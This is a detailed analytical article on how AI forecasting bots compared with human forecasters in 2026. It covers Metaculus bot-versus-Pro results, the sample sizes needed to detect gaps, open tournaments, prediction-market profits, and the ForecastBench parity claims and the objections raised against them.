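Pooling the best bots helped in spring, but only up to about ten bots. The team of four had the highest score, though its lead over the other small teams was too small to be meaningful. Scores fell as teams grew from about ten bots to about 50, then levelled off.

In the summer, teams of 30 or more again did worse than the top ten, according to Wilson, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08. That is about as far behind the Pros as the selected bot team was in the third quarter of 2024, although the questions then were all binary. The large teams do badly because their median forecast is that of a middling bot. In spring, more than a third of the field were house bots, many of them running old or weak models on the same prompt, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

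The close scores in 2026 came from a small group of bots that had just outperformed the rest of the field, so they are limited evidence about AI forecasting in general. A bot picked at random from the tournament would forecast much worse than the Pros.

### What a hundred questions can detect

The results for 2026 are often summed up as "no significant difference", which is easy to mistake for "equal". Metaculus warns that the spring 2026 result "should not be confused with a tie". Its report on late 2024 also called the Pros' lead not statistically significant (p = 0.079), and one reader commented that they had at first taken this to mean that the bots were almost as good. But the best estimate was that the bots were 8.9 points behind, with an interval that went down to −18.8, and the test was too small to settle whether the Pros were better. The Pros won the next two seasons by 17.7 and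 20 points.

The spring interval makes it possible to work out how large a test would have to be. It extends 3.62 points on either side of the average. With 99 questions, a 95% interval reaches 1.98 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error is 1.82 points. Multiplying that by the square root of 99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, is

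n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 18.2² / d²

This comes to about 2,600 questions for a difference of one point. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting them would take almost nine years, and both the bots and the Pros would have changed by then.

The summer scores appear to have varied more than the spring ones. If the summer season had about 100 shared questions, the standard deviation of its scores was about 32 points, and the test would need to be roughly three times as large.

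| True difference | Questions needed if scores vary as in spring 2026 | Questions needed if they vary as in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,600 | 8,000 |
| 2 points | 650 | 2,000 |
| 5 points | 100 | 320 |
| 10 points | 26 | 80 |

A season like spring 2026 can therefore detect a gap of about 5 points but would miss a real one-point lead more than nine times out of ten. The earlier seasons had much noisier scores but could still produce clear results because the Pros' lead was so large.

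Judging by the spring interval, the bot team was probably between 4.9 points worse and 2.4 points better than the Pros. That corresponds to giving the actual outcome between 5% less and 2% more probability than the Pros did. The bots' 2025 deficits are well outside this range, and so is a large lead for the bots. Whether a gap of up to 5 points counts as parity depends on what the forecasts are for. It would hardly matter to a reader who wants a rough idea of the chance of an election result, but it could matter a lot to a trader who makes hundreds of bets.

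The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is almost twice as wide, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are close. It is consistent with the bot team trailing or leading by 6 points. Averaging the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise spring score, gives about −1.0, with an interval from roughly −4.1 to 2.1. The best single guess is therefore that the Pro team was still very slightly ahead in 2026.

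It is also impossible to tell whether the bots improved between spring and summer. Their score rose by 1.0 point, which Wilson finds is not significant (p = 0.784), and the interval around that change runs from about −6 to +8. This range includes both no progress and the roughly 3.6 points that a gain of 0.9 points a month would have added over the four months between the two seasons. Distinguishing a one-point change between seasons from no change would take about 5,200 questions in each season, even more than measuring a one-point gap within a season. If the bots keep gaining 0.9 points a month, though, they should be 5 points ahead of the Pros about seven months after the spring tournament. A single season with scores as steady as that spring's would then have a good chance of showing that lead.

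## Bots in open tournaments and on prediction markets

In September 2026, a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to anyone, for the first time. The press has reported that a bot developer turned $35 into about $1.9 million on a prediction market. These stories get more attention than the matches between the bot team and the Pros, but they are harder to interpret because the outcomes depend on speed, effort and luck as well as forecasting skill.

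### How the Metaculus Cup works

The Cup runs once a season and has about fifty questions. In summer 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, forecasters had to predict the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. Human entrants share a $5,000 prize in proportion to their points. Bots can take part, but Metaculus doesn't pay them prizes.

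A forecaster's score on each question is a peer score averaged over the time the question is open, and forecasters are ranked by their total score. In a tournament with fifty questions, someone who averages 10 points and answers all of them gets 500 points, and ranks above someone who averages 20 points but answers only twenty, who gets 400.

Updating quickly also raises a forecaster's score. Suppose that halfway through a 60-day question, news makes the event almost certain. One forecaster moves from 50% to 95% the same day, and everyone else takes three days to make the same change. The first forecaster gains about 3 points on that question without having predicted anything better than the others. Doing this on every question would add 160 points over the season.

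A bot can check the news on all fifty questions every hour, which few people would do for a share of $5,000. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives two examples in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026). For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian electoral board's PDFs. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

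### The bots' results so far

The table shows the best bot in each Cup since summer 2025 and the highest-placed of the simple house bots that Metaculus reports on. "Active" forecasters are those who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

| Season | Best bot | Its place | House bot's place | Entrants | Active forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | Top 10 | 37th | 551 | 51 |
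| Autumn 2025 | Mantic | 4th | 23rd | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen-Chestnut | 3rd | 33rd | 1,130 | 54 |
| Summer 2026 | laertes | 1st | – | 676 | – |

Mantic, a British startup, did better than expected in both the summer and autumn 2025 seasons. *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that Mantic's summer score was more than 80% of the top humans' level, compared with an expected 40%. For the autumn, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025) put Mantic 11th.

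Press accounts of the summer 2026 Cup disagree about who won. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article by an AI agent, credits Mantic, but CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) says Mantic finished behind one other bot, laertes. The Hindustan Times names the winning developer as Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, so laertes must be his bot. He estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Humans came third and fourth, and the startup FutureSearch's bot came fifth. The figure of 676 entrants comes from the Eclibra article, so it is less reliable than the other figures in the table. None of these accounts gives point totals, so they don't show how close the leaders were.

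Bots have done well in other open contests. In the 2025 contest run by Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus, GreeneiBot2 came 9th of 2,975, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. A house bot running o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, came 11th. In Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, Mantic says it set an AI record in late 2025 by coming 17th of 147. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's bot has since beaten all the humans in that tournament.

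### What winning the Cup shows

The number of entrants makes the bots' results look more impressive than they are, because most entrants answer only a few questions. In spring 2026, fewer than 5% were active. In all three seasons, the house bot ranked the same among active forecasters as among all entrants, so everyone who beat it had answered most of the questions. A bot that wins the Cup has competed mainly against about fifty regular participants.

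Those participants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, as the Hindustan Times points out, though some are very good. Mantic says it beat six professional forecasters in autumn 2025, but that is the company's own count. The comparison with the Pro team is a better test, and a bot cannot get ahead in it by answering more questions.

Fifty questions are also too few to rank good forecasters reliably. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, according to Metaculus, the 95% confidence intervals for the ten best bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide over 297 questions. Over fifty questions, they would have been about 21 points wide. The best and worst of the ten Pros that season were less than 7 points apart. This is a rough guide to the Cup, which averages scores over time, whereas the bot tournament uses the closing forecast, but it suggests that the order of the top few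 places is mostly luck.

Bots came first, second and fifth in the Cup, but how surprising that is depends on how many good bots entered. If there were 20 equally good leading contenders and 5 of them were bots, bots would take at least three of the top five places about 7% of the time. If 10 were bots, this would happen half the time.

Results over several seasons are more informative than a single win. Astral Codex Ten compared the spring 2026 top ten with the standings midway through the summer. Two humans and two bots were in the top ten both times, while Preseen-Chestnut, third in the spring, had dropped to 40th. Drawing ten names at random from 54 active forecasters each season would produce about two repeats on average. Four is more than that, so skill seems to matter, but there is a lot of luck as well.

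Mantic has the strongest record of any bot, with a top-ten place in all four seasons. If each season had about fifty active forecasters, one of average ability would have a one-in-five chance of reaching the top ten in any season and about a one-in-600 chance of doing so in all four, so luck is a poor explanation for Mantic's results. They may still be partly due to answering every question and updating quickly, which would also help it every season.

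Mantic's chief executive, Toby Shevlane, gave CNA two examples of the bot's judgment. Early in the tournament, it gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the consensus was about 30%. He won. The bot also avoided betting heavily on the popular but mistaken view that Shakira's song "Dai Dai" would not overtake her earlier hit "Waka Waka" on the Billboard Hot 100. But Shevlane picked these two successes after the event, and one election result is almost no evidence of whether 40% or 30% was the better forecast. For as long as the two forecasts differ, the 40% forecast gains about 29 points over the 30% one if the candidate wins and loses 15 if he doesn't.

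De Neufville thinks bots are now close to skilled humans, though a year earlier he argued that they weren't. But he describes their tournament successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He wrote this during the summer Cup, when bots held five of the top ten places, including first. His caution is more credible because he works with Preseen and so has some reason to present the results favorably.

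Metaculus was similarly cautious in its review of the evidence up to May 2026. It said bots might have finished above some top forecasters in the Cup by chance, or because they were approaching the level of an individual Pro. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cited the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance. The Cup results support placing the best bots among its strongest regular participants, but they can't establish that the bots have overtaken the best humans, some of whom may not have entered.

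### Making money on Kalshi

Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the US prediction market Kalshi, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The Hindustan Times gives $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Neither newspaper explains how it checked the figure, and Astral Codex Ten's account comes from Summer.

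Trading profits have an exact connection to log scores. Suppose that a contract paying a dollar if an event happens costs 30 cents, and the opposite contract costs 70 cents. A trader with $100 thinks that the event has a 40% chance, so she spends $40 on Yes and $60 on No. If the event happens, she ends up with $133, and if it doesn't, she has $86. In each case, her money has been multiplied by

her probability for what happened / the market's probability for what happened

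Her head-to-head score against the market is 100 times the logarithm of this ratio. (In practice, she would get the same result by buying about $14 of Yes and keeping the rest in cash.) This method of sizing bets is called the Kelly rule, and it makes her money grow fastest in the long run if her probabilities are right.

Turning $35 into $1.94 million means multiplying the money by about 55,000. With Kelly betting, this requires beating the market by a total of about 1,090 points. If the 40% forecast in the example is correct, each such bet gains 2.3 points on average, so the trader would need about 480 of them, one after another, or 16 a week for seven months. A good human forecaster might well spot one contract mispriced by 10 percentage points, but finding 16 every week would be exhausting.

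The calculation leaves out fees and assumes that a trader can keep increasing her stakes. A trader with a million dollars would have to put $143,000 into a single contract at 30 cents. According to Astral Codex Ten, a trader can usually put in only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A $3,000 stake on the example contract earns $1,000 on average, so making $1.9 million would take about 1,900 bets. A bot could place that many without being more accurate than a top human on any of them. It could also profit by reading an announcement before other traders do.

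Luck could turn $35 into $2.3 million through 16 double-or-nothing wins in a row. If a million people tried this on fair coin flips, about 15 would succeed. The Straits Times reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. Very few of them would gamble so recklessly, but the sixth-best return in an exchange's history made the news because it was extreme, and nobody writes about similar bots that lost their $35.

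The newspapers don't report the number of bets. That number would help to tell luck from skill, because a profit built on thousands of small bets is very unlikely to be luck. Summer told Astral Codex Ten that he could not repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and people with similar AIs were now competing for the rest. This suggests that there were many small opportunities. The most likely explanation is therefore some skill at finding bad prices, combined with more trading than a person could do.

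FutureSearch has a more ordinary record. The Hindustan Times reported in September that its Kalshi portfolio, which started with $100,000, had gained 6% since June. Without knowing how much the portfolio's value fluctuates, it is hard to tell this gain from luck. The company also told Astral Codex Ten that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction, and that it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. These are the company's own figures, and the blog acknowledges that the stock market result could be luck. Even a profit that was not due to luck would not show that a bot is better than the best human forecasters, since some of them also make money in these markets.

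### Comparing forecasts with market prices

A fairer test of accuracy compares a model's forecasts with the prices on a fixed list of markets, so the model can't skip those it has no information about.

Few studies have compared bots with market prices on live questions. AIA Forecaster, whose developers claimed it matched superforecasters on past questions, also forecast 64 open markets in August 2025. According to Metaculus, the developers concluded that this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. On the market questions in ForecastBench, where forecasters see the price, *The Copier Line* found that none of 527 entries was demonstrably more accurate than the price, and 442 were significantly less accurate. Before the analysis corrected for the number of comparisons, two entries appeared to beat the price, about as many as would be expected by chance.

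These results are consistent with the trading profits. A bot whose forecasts matched the price on 95 of 100 markets and were more accurate on the other five could make good money by betting only on those five.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The models received only the question, without search results or market prices. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, where lower is better. Forecasting the overall share of Yes resolutions on every question would have scored about 0.216, so these models did only slightly better than a forecast that ignores the question's content.

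Newer Claude models did no better than older ones in this test, and Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. This is a little surprising, because three of the four models have training data that extends past the start of the test period, so they may have seen some of the answers. The study didn't compare the models with market prices, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether bots beat markets. It also tested the models without the news searches that competitive bots rely on.

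Market prices will become harder to beat as more bots trade. Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other co-founder, told The Straits Times that AI systems would soon dominate these markets. He sells such a system, but if he is right, a bot that only matches the market price in a few years may be matching a price set mostly by other bots, and it could be considerably more accurate than a bot that beat the price in 2026.

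## ForecastBench and the claim of parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters in the strict sense, not with Metaculus Pros. In July 2026, the institute reported that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The two groups had answered different questions about two years apart, so the result depends on how the benchmark adjusts for difficulty. On half of the questions, both groups could see a market price, and about three quarters of the leaderboard entries would have done at least as well by copying it.

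### How the benchmark works

ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates by filling templates with public data such as US economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia tables and counts of riots and battles. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual in the 30 days before December 27. Forecasters give a probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

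The other half are market questions, which the organisers take from Metaculus, Polymarket, RAND's forecasting site and Manifold, where people bet with play money. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Each question comes with a "market price" from ten days before the forecasts are due. For Metaculus, where nobody trades, this is the crowd's forecast.

The comparison with superforecasters takes place on the tournament board, where developers can enter any system with any tools. New systems appear there after 50 days, so that enough of their questions have resolved. A preliminary board shows results after about ten days, but only for dataset questions. A system's overall score on the tournament board is the average of its dataset and market scores.

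The human forecasts all date from July 2024. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes how 39 superforecasters spent nine days on a set of 200 questions. Each first forecast alone on 20 randomly chosen questions. From about halfway through, they could see and discuss each other's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast on more questions. Each question got at least three forecasts, and eight on average.

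In the first results, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.092 (lower is better). The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.114, the same as the median forecast of 500 members of the public.

The superforecasters' 200 questions consisted of 90 market questions and 110 dataset questions. *The Copier Line* counts 57 of the market questions as resolved by August 2026. The dataset questions had produced 521 results, because the benchmark scores each of them on multiple dates. The two types have equal weight, so half of the superforecasters' overall score comes from 57 questions.

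### Putting different questions on one scale

An AI system that enters ForecastBench in 2026 gets different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, and its questions may be easier or harder. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes how the benchmark has adjusted for differences in difficulty since 2025.

For dataset questions, ForecastBench links the two periods through other forecasters that answered questions in both. Suppose an older model has a Brier score of 0.12 on the 2024 questions and 0.16 on the 2026 questions. If the model is equally good in both years, the 2026 questions are harder by 0.04. A new system that scores 0.13 on the 2026 questions would then have scored 0.09 on the 2024 questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.10. ForecastBench makes this adjustment with many models and questions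 at once, using a statistical model that estimates one number for each forecaster's skill and one for each question's difficulty.

The weak point is the assumption that the older model hasn't changed. If it had got worse by 0.01 as its training data aged, the new questions would be harder by only 0.03, and the new system would merely tie with the superforecasters. ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But that lengthens the chain of comparisons between 2024 and 2026, and each added step can introduce error. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that even in 2025 the leading model, GPT-4.5, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the two were compared only through other models.

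For market questions, the benchmark makes scores from different dates comparable by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. On their 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. This method gives equal credit for beating the market by a given amount in 2024 and in 2026. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, for example because more bots are trading, the adjustment understates how good the newer AI systems are.

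The leaderboard then converts the result into the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets an index of 100, and one who always says 50% gets 50. A forecaster who says 70% for everything that happens and 30% for everything that doesn't gets 70. Before computing the index for market questions, the benchmark adds the average difficulty of all the questions back to the adjusted score. In August 2026 that average was 0.0769, so the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 became 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

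Kučinskas and colleagues at first called the index strictly proper, then withdrew the claim. On a single question with a true chance of 70%, an honest forecast of 70% would get an average index of 58, while a forecast of 100% would get 70. Over hundreds of questions, the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears, because the formula takes the square root of the average score, which no single question can change by much.

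A bigger practical problem is that the index changes when the pool of questions does. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and their adjusted score were the same as before. The newer questions were harder, which lowered everyone's index. The table shows the index next to the adjusted score, which doesn't have this problem. (The AI system's adjusted score for April is a calculation from its published index.)

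| Market questions | Index, April 2026 | Index, August 2026 | Adjusted score, April | Adjusted score, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Best named AI system | 75.8 | 76.6 | +0.002 | −0.022 |
| Market price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 | 0 | 0 |

In April, the best AI system was slightly less accurate than the market. On these figures, the best system in August was clearly more accurate than the market, by a slightly larger margin than the superforecasters had in 2024.

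### The July 2026 claim

The August leader was a system from Cassi AI that combines the forecasts of several models. On July 16, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that this system and several others were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on the tournament board. In one-sided tests of equal accuracy, the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

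As in the Metaculus matches, the lack of a statistically significant gap doesn't show that the two sides are equal. A p-value of 0.14 is weak evidence of a real difference. Cassi's 0.41 would be unsurprising if the two sides were equally good, but it would also be common if there were a modest real gap.

Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers such questions the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgment about one-off events. The lead was one point on the index, or 0.0047 in Brier score. When the confidence intervals that *The Copier Line* gives for the two sides are combined, the true difference could be anything from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. That range includes a gap as large as the superforecasters' own lead over the market.

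The system was also very new. Judging by the date in its name, it seems to have made its first forecasts on May 10, and it overtook the superforecasters on June 29, 50 days later. All its scored market questions must therefore have resolved within a few months, while some of the superforecasters' questions took up to two years. Subtracting the market's error corrects for distant events being harder to predict, but not for any difference in the superforecasters' edge over the market between short-term and long-term questions. Nobody seems to have checked whether there is such a difference.

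The AI systems' lead looks firmer on dataset questions. The institute reported that 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, with three from the company Torchcast at the top. This board had been unreliable a few months earlier. According to Good Judgment, four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. The institute says its analysis shows that early rankings are mostly stable, and it is unlikely that all 17 entries would fall back. But it also notes that these questions suit language models, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before.

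The institute cautioned that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time, and that the rankings could shift as more questions resolve. It also said the results are more consistent with parity than with AI systems being ahead, because many of the confidence intervals overlap.

Some later accounts dropped these caveats, including Astral Codex Ten's November essay, which cited ForecastBench alongside the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) was more careful, explaining in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means "statistically indistinguishable".

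### Good Judgment's objections

Eight days after the announcement, Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast*. The company sells its Superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, so it would lose sales if customers decided a cheap AI system was just as good. Its objections are still worth checking one by one.

The company mainly objects that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with human performance from July 2024. This is a good reason not to say that AI systems match superforecasters today, because people have had two years to practise and to start using AI tools. But it doesn't count against the narrower claim that AI systems now forecast about as well as the superforecasters did then.

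Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with minimal updating. "Largely alone" is an overstatement, since they shared and discussed their forecasts in the second half of the nine days. But the process was still much more limited than the company's usual one, in which at least 16 people work on each question and revise their forecasts as news comes in. The AI systems on ForecastBench can't revise their forecasts after the deadline either, so the comparison is fair in that respect, though it doesn't show how an AI system would compare with a superforecasting team hired by a client.

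A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update thought the comparison was instead unfair to the AI systems, because it set a single language model against the median of a crowd. That was a reasonable point about GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines many forecasts.

The company also objects to the questions. The institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases contain most of what a forecaster needs to answer these, so they hardly test judgment about new situations. The dataset templates have also been public since 2024, so developers can tune their systems to them, whereas the superforecasters saw them for the first time. This is a plausible reason why AI systems did well on dataset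 questions first.

Good Judgment adds that it has not found language models as good as Superforecasters in its client work, though it gives no figures and says the sample is small. It also says that the Metaculus Pros had won every comparison by a large margin, which was true only of the seasons up to mid-2025.

A new round with human forecasters would settle some of this. The institute announced one for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment expects that if the design is the same as in 2024, the new round will only provide a more recent human baseline, which will go out of date in turn.

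### What copying the market price would score

Good Judgment's last objection is that the AI systems may just be repeating the market price. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The company complained that the July announcement didn't mention this finding or examine whether the new leaders did the same.

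*The Copier Line*, which a writer using the name Dominus published in August 2026, works out how well a forecaster would do by submitting the displayed price unchanged. The price on the due date has an adjusted score of zero by definition, which is an index of 72.3. The price that forecasters see is ten days older and slightly less accurate, with a Brier score worse by 0.0076. Copying it would give an index of

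100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.9

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below this line. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it and Cassi's system 5.7.

The institute tests ordinary language models without search tools twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. According to Dominus, they typically score 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would score 70.9 by simply repeating the price, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse.

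The problem was already present in the benchmark's original 2024 results. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) note in *AIA Forecaster* that the best model had a Brier score of 0.109 on market questions, worse than the 0.096 for the market price in its prompt.

Copying the latest price can't by itself explain the score of Cassi's system, because even a perfect copy would be more than four points behind it. But beating the displayed price may take little judgment, since a system could, for example, submit Polymarket's price for a question that is thinly traded on Manifold. There is no evidence that Cassi's system does this. The superforecasters also used the price, and one of them wrote that 36% seemed "about right".

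Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and none was demonstrably more accurate. The prompt contained an older price, so a few of the 442 may have been as accurate as the price they were given.

Only two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017), appeared to beat the market before Dominus corrected for the number of tests. That correction is very demanding. A single winner among 527 entries would have needed a p-value of about 0.0001, but the lowest value Dominus's method could produce was 0.0005, so at least six entries would have had to beat the market very clearly for any to pass the correction. The finding that none passed is therefore weak evidence that Cassi's system has no edge.

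Dominus argues that the uncorrected results for these two are still worth reporting because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument holds for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human reference point since 2024, regardless of their score. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had named in July because it topped the same leaderboard, partly on the same questions. The system's p-value of 0.004 therefore overstates the certainty of its edge. Both probably do have some edge over the market, but the evidence is limited to 57 questions in one case and a few months of forecasts in the other.

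Most market questions also give forecasters little chance to improve on the market price. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that language models compete best with prediction markets when the price is near 50%, and worst when the market is almost certain. Dominus found the same pattern on ForecastBench, where half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a forecaster has an average lead of 0.02 across all market questions, and all of it comes from the other half, the average lead on that half is 0.04. A benchmark with a larger share of uncertain questions could therefore need fewer questions to distinguish good forecasters from those that copy the market price.

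### The Federal Reserve test

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* compared how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters had predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did as well as the market but no better, according to a second-hand account from Good Judgment, a company whose forecasters took part. The system may have matched the market because it relied on market data. Its explanation for the April 2026 meeting cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers, and its explanation for September 2025 cited Polymarket and a tool that calculates probabilities from futures prices. The newspaper concluded that the system did not yet have the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

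The superforecasters did better, according to the company. Before the Fed cut rates at its September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI system's was at times below 90%. An earlier *Financial Times* analysis, summarised in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, found that the superforecasters were 30% more accurate on average than futures prices in 2024 and 2025.

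The Fed sets rates at eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test covers only about 14 decisions, and markets usually have a good idea of the outcome by the last week. Forecasting a 100% chance of a cut when the market implies 92% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut comes and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't. The September forecast was right, but the superforecasters would need to be right about 24 times out of 25 in such cases to break even with the market. The results suggest that superforecasters have some skill at predicting central banks, a subject they have followed for years. They are weaker evidence about AI systems in general, because they cover only one system and it relied on market prices.

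### Parity claims from questions already resolved

Two earlier claims of human-level AI forecasting came from backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened without, in theory, knowing the answers. Developers like backtests because they don't have to wait for results. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a start-up can in effect wipe its bot's memory, change its instructions and run it again on the same questions, which is impossible with a person.

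A model's training data may include the answers to the questions it is tested on, because the official cutoff date is only approximate and later training can add newer facts. Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't help much. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers merely asked models to pretend that they didn't know. If the answer was in the training data, you can't tell from a good score alone whether the model predicted it or remembered it.

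A bot can also learn the outcome through a search engine. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A bot that is supposed to be forecasting in July might search for "Google stock price analysis" and find an article that reports the result. Limiting the search to older pages doesn't reliably prevent this, because websites update their articles and search engines get the dates wrong.

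Phan and colleagues made the first of the two claims in 2024, about a system they had developed called 539. On 177 past Metaculus questions, it had a Brier score of 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the site's human crowd. Metaculus lists several problems with this result. The system's original forecasts scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. It beat the crowd only after the developers applied a statistical correction for over-cautious forecasts, which they did not apply to the crowd. Search results may also have leaked some of the answers. Another researcher, Danny Halawi, tested the system on different questions and did not reproduce the result. Even without leaks, a lead of 0.0018 on 177 questions would be hard to distinguish from luck.

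The AIA Forecaster is a much more serious attempt. Alur and colleagues, a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, presented it in November 2025 and tested it on several sets of questions.

| Questions | Number | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original round | 498 | 0.1076 | 0.1110 | – |
| ForecastBench, August 2025 version | 602 | 0.1099 | 0.1152 | – |
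| ForecastBench, market questions only | 76 | 0.0753 | 0.0740 | 0.0965 |
| Heavily traded markets, past | 1,610 | 0.1258 | – | 0.1106 |
| Heavily traded markets, live | 64 | 0.1002 | – | 0.1111 |

The system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. On the market questions, it did so when its prompt included the market price, which the superforecasters also had. Without the price, it scored 0.085. It did worse than the market on the larger set of heavily traded questions about politics, economics and technology. Its forecasts still contained information that the market lacked, since an average weighted about two thirds toward the market and one third toward the system scored 0.106, better than either alone.

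Alur and colleagues had a language model check the search results for leaks. They also checked 502 cases by hand and found 25 leaks, nine of which the language model had missed. They estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked information. Removing everything the language model had flagged worsened the Brier score by only 0.0002, compared with a lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters. If the leaks it missed were similar to the ones it caught, they were too few to matter. But the missed leaks could be different, and a leak that reveals the answer can improve the score a lot. Knowing the answers to about 3% of the questions would be enough to produce the whole lead.

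The live test avoids this problem, but it had only 64 resolved questions and no superforecasters to compare with. Metaculus considers the AIA Forecaster report's claim of parity the best of those based on backtests, but says none of them is conclusive.

Humans clearly led in live results from the same periods, both in the Metaculus matches and on ForecastBench, where superforecasters still led GPT-4.5 in October 2025 with a Brier score of 0.081 against its 0.101. Neither 539 nor the AIA Forecaster is known to have taken part in these comparisons, so the results don't directly refute the claims about them, but they make the 2024 claim in particular look premature.

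By summer 2026, both ForecastBench and the matches against the Metaculus Pros had produced live evidence of AI systems at about the level these claims had described. Wilson's summer result is the stronger evidence of how AI compares with people today, because the Pros and the bots answered the same questions at the same time.

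## What makes the bots better

Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, the bot team gained almost 19 points on the Pros. The midpoints of the two seasons were a little over nine months apart, so if better language models add 0.9 points a month, they would account for about 8.5 points. The other 10 or so could come from better code around the models, fixes to bugs that hurt scores, or luck. The mix affects how fast bots can continue to improve, because new models keep coming out but a developer can fix each bug only once.

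### One question from start to finish

The spring 2026 tournament's question on whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15 shows how much bots differ. A house bot gives its model the question, some background, the resolution criteria, a summary of recent news and the date. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that leads to each answer. The prompt also includes the standard forecasting advice to lean towards the status quo. The bot runs this prompt five times.

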